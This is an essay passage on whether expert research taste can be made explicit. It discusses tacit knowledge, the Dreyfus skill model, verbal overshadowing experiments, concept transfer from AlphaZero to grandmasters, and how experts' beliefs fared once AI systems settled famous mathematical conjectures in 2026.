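Others doubt that communities know things. In a review of the book, Taber sums up Collins's view as making individuals parasites that feed on knowledge located in society. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) objects that Collins's evidence shows only that people learn by interacting, which does not require any knowledge that belongs to the group. If so, a field's standards are just habits that individuals have picked up from each other, and those habits may differ. A debater who tells a judge what "the field" considers important could then be describing the standards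 of only her part of it.

In *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, Pinch (2013) sees a tension between this work and the rest of Collins's sociology. Collins treats tacit knowledge as something real that a laboratory either has or lacks, but elsewhere he treats scientific results as settled by agreement among scientists. The difference matters for research taste because if a good direction is one that will work, an expert's taste can be wrong even when all her colleagues share it, whereas if it is one that the field will come to accept, good taste largely means predicting one's colleagues.

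Zwart (2013), in *Collins's taxonomy of tacit knowledge*, usefully suggests that anyone who calls knowledge tacit or explicit should say for whom and when. The advice about pork fat had been available to English readers since 1985, but the Glasgow group was still using a commercial grease when Checkhov arrived.

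## Chess players, pilots and the claim that experts stop following rules

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician there, thought that rules like the ones interviewers drew out of the neonatal nurses describe how beginners work. In their view, an expert follows no rules, not even unconscious ones. If asked for her rules, she will give the ones she learned as a beginner and no longer uses. If the Dreyfuses are right, asking a researcher to justify her choice of direction produces a poor account of her taste, and perhaps a worse choice.

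### From novice to grandmaster

The brothers first set out their model in 1980, in a report that the US Air Force paid for, and later adjusted the stages. Dreyfus (2004), in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, follows a chess player through all five:

1. A novice learns features she can recognise without knowing the game, such as how many points each piece is worth. She also learns rules that use them, for example to exchange pieces whenever she captures more points than she loses.
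2. An advanced beginner has seen enough positions to recognise things nobody has defined exactly, such as a weakened king's side. She can now follow the maxim "attack a weakened king's side", which would have been no use to her before.
3. A competent player notices so much that she needs a plan to tell her what to ignore. She decides to attack the king and stops worrying about pieces that play no part in the attack. No rule told her to choose this plan, so she feels responsible if it fails.
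4. A proficient player, roughly a master, sees at once that the position calls for an attack, but she still has to calculate how to carry it out.
5. An expert, or grandmaster, sees the move as well.

Dreyfus thinks players get past the third stage only if they care about their results. He relies on Patricia Benner's study of student nurses, in which those who avoided involvement stagnated. He advises players to replay their successes and failures in their minds and let them sink in, without analysing them. This is odd advice for chess, where strong players routinely analyse the games they lose.

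### Rules the expert no longer uses

Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist who helped invent expert systems, held the opposite view. These programs imitated specialists by applying rules that engineers had collected from them. Feigenbaum thought experts had practised their rules until they no longer had to attend to them, as people do when they learn to tie their shoes, so a patient interviewer could recover the rules.

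When Feigenbaum suggested a rule to an expert he was interviewing, the expert would sometimes agree and then add that anyone who saw enough patients or rocks would find it wasn't true after all. Feigenbaum complained that knowledge was threatening to become "ten thousand special cases".

Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, reply that an expert's knowledge consists of special cases. She has stored the outcomes of tens of thousands of situations and responds to a new one as she learned to respond to others like it. To show what happens when engineers ask experts for rules anyway, they describe a checkers program that Arthur Samuel began at IBM in 1947, using rules he got from master players. After 35 years of work, it could beat any amateur but was still not a champion. Samuel blamed the masters for not knowing enough about their own thinking.

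The brothers concluded that programs built on experts' rules would be "at best competent", which was too pessimistic. Chess engines overtook the best human players in the 1990s by combining human knowledge with a search through enormous numbers of positions. We learn little from this about how grandmasters think, but it shows that explicit considerations can be useful even if they describe an expert badly.

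The brothers' claim also conflates the idea that no rule operates in the expert's head with the idea that nobody could write down a rule that matches what she does. These ideas matter differently for legibility, because a judge needs only the written rule. In the 1980 report, *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, the brothers admit that they have no argument in principle against stored rules and say only that there is "not a shred of experimental evidence" for them.

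### The chess master and the instructor pilots

Their own evidence was mostly performers' descriptions of their experience, along with instruction manuals and interviews with pilots. In one of the few experiments, Stuart Dreyfus had Julio Kaplan, an international master (the rank below grandmaster), play a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move. While he played, Kaplan had to add up numbers that he heard at about one per second. He more than held his own over a series of games.

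Kaplan can hardly have been weighing alternatives in words while doing sums, so the experiment is decent evidence that a strong player can find good moves without much conscious calculation. But Feigenbaum would have predicted the same result, since arithmetic wouldn't interfere with rules that run unconsciously. Dreyfus also tested only one player and didn't compare these games with games Kaplan played without the sums, so it is hard to tell how much they weakened his play.

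The pilots are a better example. Air Force instructors taught beginners a fixed rule for scanning the cockpit instruments and believed they still used it themselves. According to the Dreyfuses, psychologists recorded the instructors' eye movements in a simulator and found that their scanning varied from one situation to the next instead of following the rule. The story probably comes from *Visual Scanning*, a mid-1970s Air Force comparison of student and instructor pilots.

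The instructors were sincere but wrong about their own skill, as the brothers would expect. Anyone who had asked them how to read the instruments would have learned how novices do it. But experts can break a simple rule and still follow a pattern, and later researchers found some patterns in how experienced pilots scan. *Pilots' visual scanning behaviors during an instrument landing system approach* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which experienced pilots looked at most instruments more often and more briefly than novices did. PsyPost's *Experienced pilots eye motions are more structured when flying* describes a simulator experiment in which the more experienced pilots made fewer and longer fixations. These results conflict on how long an expert looks, perhaps because the tasks were different. Still, a researcher with an eye tracker could learn a good deal about expert scanning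 that the instructors couldn't have explained.

The 1980 report also describes judges who set bail and passed sentence in a laboratory, where they followed the published guidelines. In real courtrooms, the same judges relied heavily on the recommendations of attorneys and probation officers. The brothers take this as a sign that experience had replaced rules with something else. But "do what the probation officer recommends" is also a rule, and a very simple one. The observers worked it out by watching the judges in court, whereas the judges' behaviour in the laboratory would have misled them.

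### Stored patterns and looking ahead

Psychologists who study chess agree that masters rely heavily on recognition, but they are more specific about what a master recognises. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot did the early work. As Kahneman and Klein summarise it, grandmasters could usually find the most promising moves quickly, while mediocre players often didn't consider them.

William Chase and Herbert Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master did far better than weaker players when the position came from a real game, but the advantage almost disappeared when the pieces were placed at random. So masters remember real positions well because they know many common groups of pieces, which Chase and Simon called chunks, and not because they have unusually good memories in general. They can remember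 a group as easily as a beginner remembers one pawn.

Reingold et al. (2001) explain how this could produce a move. The chunks, and larger structures called templates, work like an index. A familiar group of pieces leads the master to information in long-term memory that suggests plausible moves. In a more recent experiment, de Winter et al. gave players 20 seconds with each of 30 positions but sometimes let them see only a small window of the board at a time. With the smallest window, the experts lost much of their advantage.

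The Dreyfuses could say that this is what they meant by responding to whole situations, but a chunk has parts. A psychologist can list the pieces in it, change one and see whether the master still recognises it. The master's knowledge can therefore be examined, though reading through all 50,000 or more chunks would be impractical.

Fernand Gobet and Philippe Chassy argue that chunks and search together explain chess better than the five stages do. According to *Dreyfus model of skill acquisition*, they say there is no empirical evidence that expertise develops in stages, and much evidence that experts often solve problems slowly, for instance by looking ahead in chess.

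A grandmaster's first idea is very good, but looking ahead helps him find a better one. In *The Role of Intuition and Deliberative Thinking in Experts' Superior Tactical Decision-Making*, Jerad Moxley, K. Anders Ericsson and colleagues (2012) asked experts and weaker players to think aloud while solving chess problems. They used a computer to compare the first move each player came up with to the move he finally chose. Both groups found significantly better moves by thinking longer, on easy problems as well as hard ones.

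In *Intuitions Without Concepts Lose the Game* (2011), the philosopher Barbara Montero and her coauthor C. D. A. Evans go further and argue that even the intuitive part of chess is thoroughly rational. On their account, features such as a weak king make a player feel that a move is right, and she can usually name those features. *Hubert Dreyfus on Perceptual Expertise* likewise concludes that expert perception depends on concepts. If so, much of a chess player's intuition is already legible, although being able to give a reason for a move doesn't prove that the reason produced it.

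### When things are not proceeding normally

In *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, Rousse and Dreyfus (2021) complain that critics such as Gobet and Montero caricature the original claim, which was about what experts do "when things are proceeding normally". When a situation is too new for intuition to apply, an expert goes back to reasoning from rules and maxims, like a less skilled performer. Even in a familiar situation, she may use spare time to test her first impression by imagining alternatives or attending to details that seem irrelevant.

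This position is sensible, but it removes much of what made the theory alarming for research. Things are rarely proceeding normally when a researcher chooses a direction, and she usually has weeks to think. The brothers' own account therefore implies that she should deliberate, and that at least some of her deliberation should consist of reasons she can tell someone else.

Rousse and Dreyfus's most dramatic example is the Mann Gulch fire in Montana in August 1949. Wagner Dodge was leading a team of firefighters up a grassy hill with the fire gaining on them. He suddenly told them to drop their tools, lit a fire in the grass in front of them and ordered them to lie down in the ashes. Nobody did, because they thought he had gone mad. Dodge survived in the burnt patch. Thirteen men died, and only two others escaped.

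Rousse and Dreyfus suggest that Dodge had seen the tall grass only as an obstacle until he looked again and realised it could save him. That is a guess about what he was thinking, but his failure to persuade his crew is much better documented. His idea that a fire can't burn the same grass twice was easy enough to state. The crew couldn't understand his judgment only because he had no time to explain it and they had no time to think about it.

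### Experts on the witness stand

The brothers' political conclusion is that a society that makes its experts justify themselves will lose their expertise. They imagine a ballistics expert who has seen thousands of bullets and the guns that fired them, and who has no doubt that the bullet in a case came from a particular gun. If he says only that, the opposing lawyer will ridicule him and the jury will ignore him. So he uses rules to connect individual marks on the bullet to marks on the gun, and "in this he is no expert". The courts end up ignoring some wise and honest witnesses and seeking out people who are good at sounding scientific.

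A research debate could go wrong in the same way. Dreyfus and Dreyfus add that judges seldom explain why they follow one precedent rather than another, though they rarely let witnesses leave their own judgments unexplained.

In *Dreyfus on expertise*, Selinger and Crease (2002) object that Dreyfus treats society as a possible danger to experts but gives no hint that experts might endanger society. They cite real controversies over expert advice as counterexamples. They also think he wrongly assumes that experts shed their prejudices during training. They grant, however, that his model explains why experts are more than ideologues and why their authority doesn't come only from knowing the right people.

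Their objection seems decisive against the ballistics example. If the witness is wrong and can't name the features his judgment rests on, the defendant's lawyer has nothing to question, and a second expert who disagrees can only report a different feeling. The witness may not discover his mistake either, because examiners rarely learn for certain which gun fired a bullet. He may have become confident over thousands of cases without getting much feedback.

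The court could check the witness without asking for rules by having him match bullets whose origin someone else knows and counting his mistakes. The brothers might well accept this, since they complain that juries ignore a witness's "past record". But a researcher who makes one strategic choice every few years has little record to check, so anyone judging her has to rely on her reasons.

### Does giving reasons make judgment worse?

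Experiments can test whether justifying a judgment makes it worse. In the best-known one, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters for *Consumer Reports* had ranked far apart. Half of the students then wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others answered questions about something unrelated. Then everyone rated the jams. The average correlation with the experts' ranking was 0.55 for students who hadn't analysed their reasons and 0.11 for those who had.

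Wilson and Schooler think the students wrote down whatever was easy to put into words, such as how lumpy a jam was, and then changed their minds to match. In a second experiment, students who analysed their reasons were less likely to choose the college courses that earlier students had rated most highly. Debate carries the same danger, except that here people are persuaded by their own easily stated reasons.

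The tasters who provided the standard were also analysing the jams, since they scored them on separate qualities such as sweetness. Unlike the students, they had practice at this and a vocabulary for it. The experiment suggests that people shouldn't give reasons in terms they have never learned to use, which is a narrower warning than the Dreyfuses'.

Something similar can happen to people who know more about the subject. Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine (1999), in *Effects of Reasons Analysis on the Accuracy of Predicting Basketball Games*, found that self-described basketball experts picked fewer winners in a real tournament if they listed their reasons. John McMackin and Paul Slovic (2000), in *When Does Explicit Justification Impair Decision Making?*, found that giving reasons made people worse at guessing how much others would like an advertisement, but better at estimating facts such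 as the length of a river. Choosing a research project involves both kinds of judgment. Estimating how long the apparatus will take to build is rather like estimating the length of a river, and predicting whether other scientists will find the result exciting is rather like guessing how much others will like an advertisement.

Schooler also studied what he called verbal overshadowing, in which describing something in words makes people worse at a task that depends on it. He, Stellan Ohlsson and Kevin Brooks gave people insight problems in *Thoughts Beyond Words* (1993). People tend to solve such problems suddenly after being stuck, as when they have to turn a triangle of ten coins upside down by moving only three. People who had to put their thinking into words solved fewer insight problems than people who worked in silence. Talking did not interfere with problems that people could solve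 step by step.

This hasn't held up well, which is good news for anyone who wants scientists to explain a half-formed idea. *Verbalization and Problem Solving* (Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty, 2010) compared 40 people who thought aloud with 40 who kept silent. Thinking aloud did more harm on spatial problems than on verbal ones, but the harm didn't differ significantly between problems that required insight and those that didn't. *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 comparisons involving almost 3,500 people and found that thinking aloud had practically no effect on average (a correlation of −0.03). People who had to describe or explain what they were doing performed better, on average, than people who worked in silence.

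Verbal overshadowing does occur with faces. In the original experiment, people who described a bank robber after watching a video were 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up. When many laboratories repeated the experiment for a *Registered Replication Report* (Alogna and colleagues, 2014), the drop was 4 points when people wrote the description immediately after the video and 16 points when they wrote it 20 minutes later.

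So the harm is greatest for things people usually recognize by sight and have few words for, like the skin conditions that dermatologists diagnosed less well after reading a list. A researcher looking at an odd trace on a screen may face the same problem. When she compares two written proposals, she is already working with words, so explaining herself seems at least as likely to help as to hurt. However, none of these experiments tested scientists choosing projects.

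### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

If putting some judgments into words does make them worse, there may be other ways to pass them on. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) taught chess ideas to four of the world's best players without describing the ideas. The ideas came from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that tries out continuations.

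AlphaZero can't say why it prefers a move, so the researchers looked for its reasons inside the network. They took a position and compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with a worse one that it had considered. At each step t, the activity of a layer of the network is a long list of numbers, z⁺ₜ for the preferred line and z⁻ₜ for the worse one. They then searched for another list, v, that satisfies

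v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

while keeping the sum of the absolute values in v as small as possible, so that most of them are zero. The product v · z measures how strongly an idea is present. A list v that meets the condition therefore stands for something that the preferred plan has more of than the alternative. If the point of the plan was to avoid something, the inequality goes the other way.

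This produces many candidates, most of them useless. To test whether an idea was teachable, the researchers chose an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely picked the same move as the full version in positions involving that idea. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 percent of the rest because they could not reconstruct v better from the patterns of network activity in AlphaZero's own games than from those in human games.

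Human players may well have words for some of the concepts AlphaZero learned. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found many familiar human concepts in the network. Schut and colleagues looked for unfamiliar ones, and they say their descriptions may not fully capture what they found. They describe one idea as using the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive ends, which could describe many good chess moves.

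In one position, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to tempt Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn left Black's king slightly exposed, so White could later give up a queen, worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost. The novice's rule about counting points forbids the sacrifice, and the grandmaster missed it too.

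Each grandmaster worked on three or four ideas. They first solved four puzzles for each idea. Then they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated. Finally they tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. Nobody told them what the ideas were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's moves | Solved afterwards |
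|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 percent to 47 percent. They improved on 8 of the 13 ideas, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per idea. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each idea counts equally, whole-number changes that total 11 with this split must have a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is still more than twice that minimum, but it is much less certain than the published figure suggests.

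The grandmasters may also have learned something simpler than the ideas, such as to look for strange moves after seeing a dozen of them. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think players at this level search for unusual moves anyway. They had a good control for the neural network, which learned much less from random positions out of AlphaZero's games than from positions that shared an idea, but they had no such control for the humans. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), notes that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move and rejected it. Those players had found the move but needed a better sense of its value.

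With these reservations, the study is an example of one player's judgment reaching another without a verbal argument. The continuations partly served as an argument, since a grandmaster who doubted a move could follow the line and see where it led. A laboratory could try the same with students by showing them pairs of old proposals with the better one marked. But the marking would have to be reliable. It was reasonable to treat AlphaZero's moves as correct because it plays better than any human, and no scientist has a comparable record at choosing problems.

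## Mathematicians' confidence in statements and approaches they cannot yet prove

Mathematicians often agree that a conjecture is true long before anyone can prove it. They agree much less about which approach will lead to a proof. Choosing an approach is closer to what people usually mean by research taste, but belief in a conjecture also guides research, because someone who believes it will look for a proof rather than a counterexample. In 2026, AI systems settled many famous conjectures, so we can now compare what experts expected with what is true.

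### Evidence short of a proof

The mathematician George Pólya described how people reason about unproved statements in *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954). In his basic pattern, A implies B, and B turns out to be true, which makes A more credible. How much more depends on how likely B would have been if A were false. Suppose that A starts with a probability of 0.5, and that B would hold with a chance of 0.2 if A were false. Then

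P(A | B) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.83.

Confirming a second, independent consequence of the same kind would raise this to 0.96. But if B had a 90 percent chance of holding even when A is false, confirming B would raise the probability of A only from 0.5 to 0.53.

Pólya didn't think mathematicians could agree on such probabilities. In his view, anyone can use the pattern to tell whether their confidence should rise or fall, but how much it should change depends on their background. An outsider can easily follow the formula and still not know whether to put in 0.2 or 0.9.

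The choice matters a great deal for the Riemann hypothesis, which states that all the relevant zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed lie on a single line. Riemann thought this "sehr wahrscheinlich" (very likely) in 1859, as Claude, Anthropic's AI model, recounts in an August 2026 paper. By 2021, mathematicians had used computers to check about twelve trillion zeros, and all were on the line.

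False statements about primes can pass extensive numerical tests. One standard formula overestimates the number of primes below x for every x tested. J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it sometimes underestimates, and the first underestimate is probably near 10³¹⁶. Many mathematicians were more impressed by André Weil's proof in the 1940s of a close analogue of the Riemann hypothesis, for curves over finite number systems, than by the numerical evidence.

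### The case for P ≠ NP

The most famous open question in computer science is whether P = NP. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P contains those it can also solve quickly. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows how to find one much faster than by trying every possible group.

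William Gasarch, who writes the *Computational Complexity* blog with Fortnow, has polled researchers three times on whether P = NP. The share who believed that P ≠ NP rose from 61 percent in 2002 to 83 percent in 2012 and 88 percent in 2019, when it was 99 percent among experts. The percentages show how common the belief is, but not researchers' reasons for it.

In *The Scientific Case for P≠NP* (2014), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives reasons to believe that P≠NP. His best argument is that fast algorithms for many different problems often reach, but never cross, a limit beyond which P would equal NP. He calls this limit an invisible electric fence. For example, if each clause of a formula contains three different variables, setting the variables to true or false at random satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved that if a fast algorithm could guarantee even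 slightly more than 7/8 whenever the whole formula can be satisfied, P would equal NP. If P = NP, fast algorithms could cross such limits, and it would be strange that researchers working on so many different problems all stopped at them.

Someone with no training in the field can follow this argument. It fits Pólya's pattern well, because the evidence would be surprising if P equalled NP. It isn't conclusive, since the fast algorithms might exist but be too complicated for anyone to have found.

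In about 2024, Gasarch wrote down three reasons for believing that the hardest problems in NP have no fast algorithms. He published them in November 2026 in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*. One is that many people have looked for such algorithms and failed. He finds it more persuasive that a fast algorithm for any one of these problems would give fast algorithms for all of them. His third reason is "just my opinion".

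He then listed three other conjectures for which he had only the first and third reasons. One was that 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero, takes about n² steps. Another was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points takes about n³ steps. The third, the exponential time hypothesis, was that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether all the clauses in a formula like Håstad's can be true at once.

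All three conjectures were disproved in October 2026. Anthropic found algorithms that take n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for shortest routes, and OpenAI found one for 3-SAT that takes less than exponential time. Gasarch had also believed the unique games conjecture, which concerns the difficulty of finding approximate solutions, and OpenAI proved it that month. He scores himself one out of four.

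These results weaken the argument from failed searches wherever it appears. Suppose someone gave a 50 percent probability to the conjecture that no faster algorithm exists, and a 20 percent chance that researchers would miss such an algorithm for decades if it did exist. The researchers' failure to find one would raise the conjecture's probability to 83 percent. If the chance of missing it was really 80 percent, the same failure would raise the probability only to 56 percent. P ≠ NP loses some support as a result, but the fence and Gasarch's second reason still support it.

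An outsider who counted the papers that assumed the exponential time hypothesis might also have overestimated the support for it. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers studied the hypothesis because it implied so many other results. Those implications made it useful but were not evidence that it was true.

### Elegance as a guide

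In a 1908 lecture, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré recalled that an important idea about a class of functions came to him as he stepped onto a bus, and that he felt completely certain of it before checking it. Poincaré thought that the unconscious mind tries a huge number of combinations of ideas and makes us aware only of those that appeal to a mathematician's sense of beauty. Jacques Hadamard, in *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* (1945), agreed and argued that the same sense should guide the choice of what to study.

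Both men relied on their memories of how good ideas had come to them, which are weak evidence that beautiful ideas tend to be good. Poincaré also noticed that when one of these sudden ideas turned out to be false, it would usually have been elegant if true.

Gasarch describes a taste for "pretty" numbers in Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026). In 1976, two researchers independently discovered a fast method for finding a round trip through a set of cities at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest one. Some people thought no fast method could do better, and 1.5 looked like a natural limit. In 2020, three computer scientists lowered the factor to 1.5 − 1/10³⁶.

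Matrix multiplication was a bigger test of this taste. Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes roughly n^ω steps, and for more than fifty years nobody knew ω. The method students learn gives 3, and by August 2026 the best known method gave 2.371177. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues were often extremely confident that the true value was 2, though he saw no strong argument for it. In October, OpenAI found a method that gives 2.25. Gasarch thought 2.25 was pretty enough to be the final answer, and in November OpenAI proved that it is, at least for methods that use only ordinary arithmetic.

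Gasarch had a good hunch about the number 2.25, but he admits in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that he had never considered that anyone might prove it. He would have come to believe it simply because nobody improved on it for a while.

### What a proof leaves out

A judge can use a proof to decide whether a statement is true, but may learn very little from it about why anyone thought the approach would work. William Thurston, a leading geometer, observed in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that an expert can often explain a result to a colleague in minutes with sketches and gestures, then publish a paper that takes the same colleague hours or days to decode.

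Early in his career, Thurston proved so many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, that other mathematicians left the field. He thought this was partly because his papers presented the theorems without the way of thinking behind them. In his later work, he put much more effort into passing on that way of thinking, and others built on it.

Fortnow had a similar experience as a reader. As a new graduate student in 1985, he spent many hours checking a difficult handwritten proof until he thought he had verified every step. When he presented it, his supervisor stopped him and asked for the intuition. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026). He understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

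However, mathematicians can sometimes give explicit reasons against an approach. In 1975, Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay proved that a family of methods cannot settle whether P = NP, because those methods would work equally well in imaginary settings where the answers differ. Researchers have since found two more barriers of this kind, and anyone who proposes a new approach to the problem has to explain how it gets past all three. A debater could use a barrier to rule out an approach, and a judge could have an expert or a computer check the argument. But hundreds of approaches might get past every known barrier, and mathematicians would need some other way to choose among them.

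### The first Polymath project

In early 2009, the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited anyone interested to join him in the comments on his blog to look for a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. The theorem concerns strings of the digits 1, 2 and 3. Three strings form a line if they come from one template by replacing the wildcard x with 1, 2 and 3 in turn. For example, the template 2x1x gives the line 2111, 2212 and 2313. According to the theorem, any collection containing a fixed share of all strings of a given length must include a line once the strings are long enough.

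Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had proved this in 1991 using advanced methods, so nobody doubted the statement. The only question was whether a more elementary approach would work. Gowers proposed one based on a result about triangles in networks and explained why he thought it had a chance.

Over the next 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 substantive comments, and Gowers then announced that they had probably succeeded. They had not used his approach. The final proof shows that a collection without a line must be denser in some smaller, well-organised part of the space than in the whole. Repeating the argument within that part gives a still denser part, and so on. Since the density can't rise above 100 percent, the collection must contain a line.

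These comments are some of the best evidence that mathematicians can argue about approaches in writing. Participants gave reasons for trying an idea, others found problems with it, and the group moved away from a very eminent mathematician's plan. Participants could also try an idea on short strings and report the results the same day, which must have settled many disagreements that arguments alone would not have.

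The first Polymath project is weaker evidence about what an outside judge could do, because the people weighing the arguments were mostly strong mathematicians and Gowers had chosen the problem before the discussion started. Among later Polymath projects, one greatly reduced the gap within which infinitely many pairs of primes are known to lie, while activity on several others gradually stopped.

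### The conjectures that fell in 2026

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, but many were surprised to see a proof so soon. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Claude's forecast was no better, giving the hypothesis a 0.05 percent chance of being solved within a 40-day window, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

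Experts had not agreed on an approach either. Connes's *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) surveys 165 years of attempts and adds a new one. *A cute problem goes big* (Plus, 2019) describes a team that revived an approach other mathematicians had abandoned.

Instead of using either of these, Alpöge and Claude started from an argument that Sergei Stepanov had devised for the analogue Weil proved. Stepanov limited the number of points on a curve by constructing a function that is zero, along with many of its derivatives, at every one of them. A function of limited complexity can have only so many zeros of this kind, which limits the number of points. Whole numbers have no obvious derivatives, so Alpöge and Claude replaced the derivatives with a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another.

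In the letter Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he decided to combine two ideas from a simpler problem and found the right setting for them, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. For example, Claude suggested that a sum over the numbers up to X needed a chain of √X lifts. Alpöge found this astonishing, then added, "what else could it be?" The choice seemed natural once he had seen it, much as weaker grandmasters could appreciate Kasparov's ideas when someone led them through the moves. His account makes part of the choice legible, at least to number theorists, but he wrote it after the approach had worked.

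The proof is 17 million lines of computer-checked code. Alpöge's attempt to translate it into English ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026).

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. It concerns two quantities calculated from a table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly, but the proofs show that no method can calculate the permanent with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications.

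Experts had believed since the late 1970s that VP ≠ VNP, with good reason. Leslie Valiant had shown that an efficient method for computing the permanent would give one for a huge class of other calculations. But a leading plan for proving the conjecture relied on algebraic geometry, and Anthropic's proof uses almost none, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). According to Faisal's *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026), a research version of Claude found the proof, and Anthropic's staff helped only with the presentation.

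Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and experts were wrong about the answer. In a square grid with a spacing of one unit, each point has four neighbours at that distance, which makes about 2n pairs. A finer grid with a spacing of one-fifth of a unit gives each point twelve such neighbours, because 3² + 4² = 5², which makes about 6n pairs. Most experts thought that grids of this kind were essentially the best possible, as OpenAI (2026) recalled in May when it announced that one of its models had found an infinite family of better arrangements.

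Mathematicians seem to have believed the conjecture mainly because nobody had found anything better in 80 years. Yet the best proven upper bound, roughly n^(4/3), left plenty of room for improvement. If most people believed the conjecture, few may have spent long looking for a counterexample. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who calls the model's solution the first autonomous AI result he finds exciting in itself.

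The stated grounds turn out to be a fairly good guide to which beliefs survived:

| What many experts believed | Main grounds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The Riemann hypothesis | Trillions of checked zeros and a proven analogue | True |
| VP ≠ VNP | An efficient method for the permanent would make a huge class of calculations easy | True |
| Square grids are essentially best for unit distances | Nobody had found anything better | False |
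| ω = 2 | No strong argument, in Aaronson's view | False |
| 3SUM takes about n² steps | Nobody had found anything faster | False |
| Shortest routes take about n³ steps | Nobody had found anything faster | False |
| The exponential time hypothesis | Nobody had found anything faster | False |

The two beliefs that survived had support beyond a failed search or a sense of what the answer should be. A judge who knew none of the mathematics could have sorted the seven beliefs correctly by asking only what supported each one. But seven famous cases are a small and unrepresentative sample, and patterns are easy to find once the answers are known. The best evidence that the pattern is real comes from Gasarch, who noted which of his beliefs lacked a stronger reason before any of them was disproved.

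### Whether taste still matters

People still mostly choose the problems (strategic taste), but AI models now choose many of the approaches (tactical taste). Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model solved 372 major open problems in one release in October, but that these were under 10 percent of the problems it was given.

*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes text messages from Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent her career working towards the unique games conjecture, on the night OpenAI released its proof. She could barely read the proof, and complained that it used earlier work without explaining how it got around known impossibility results. It relies on a strange new code, and she still suspected that a more natural one would do. But she thought mathematics might become "heavenly" for people with vision, because AI could check and carry out their ideas.

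In *The Navier-Stokes Week AI*, Tristan Buckmaster (2026), who works on the equations of fluid flow, is less settled about it. A mathematician and a model had done in a month what he expected to take years. He compares this to Garry Kasparov's loss to the chess computer Deep Blue, and thinks people in the field will have to reconsider how they decide what is worth working on for a lifetime.

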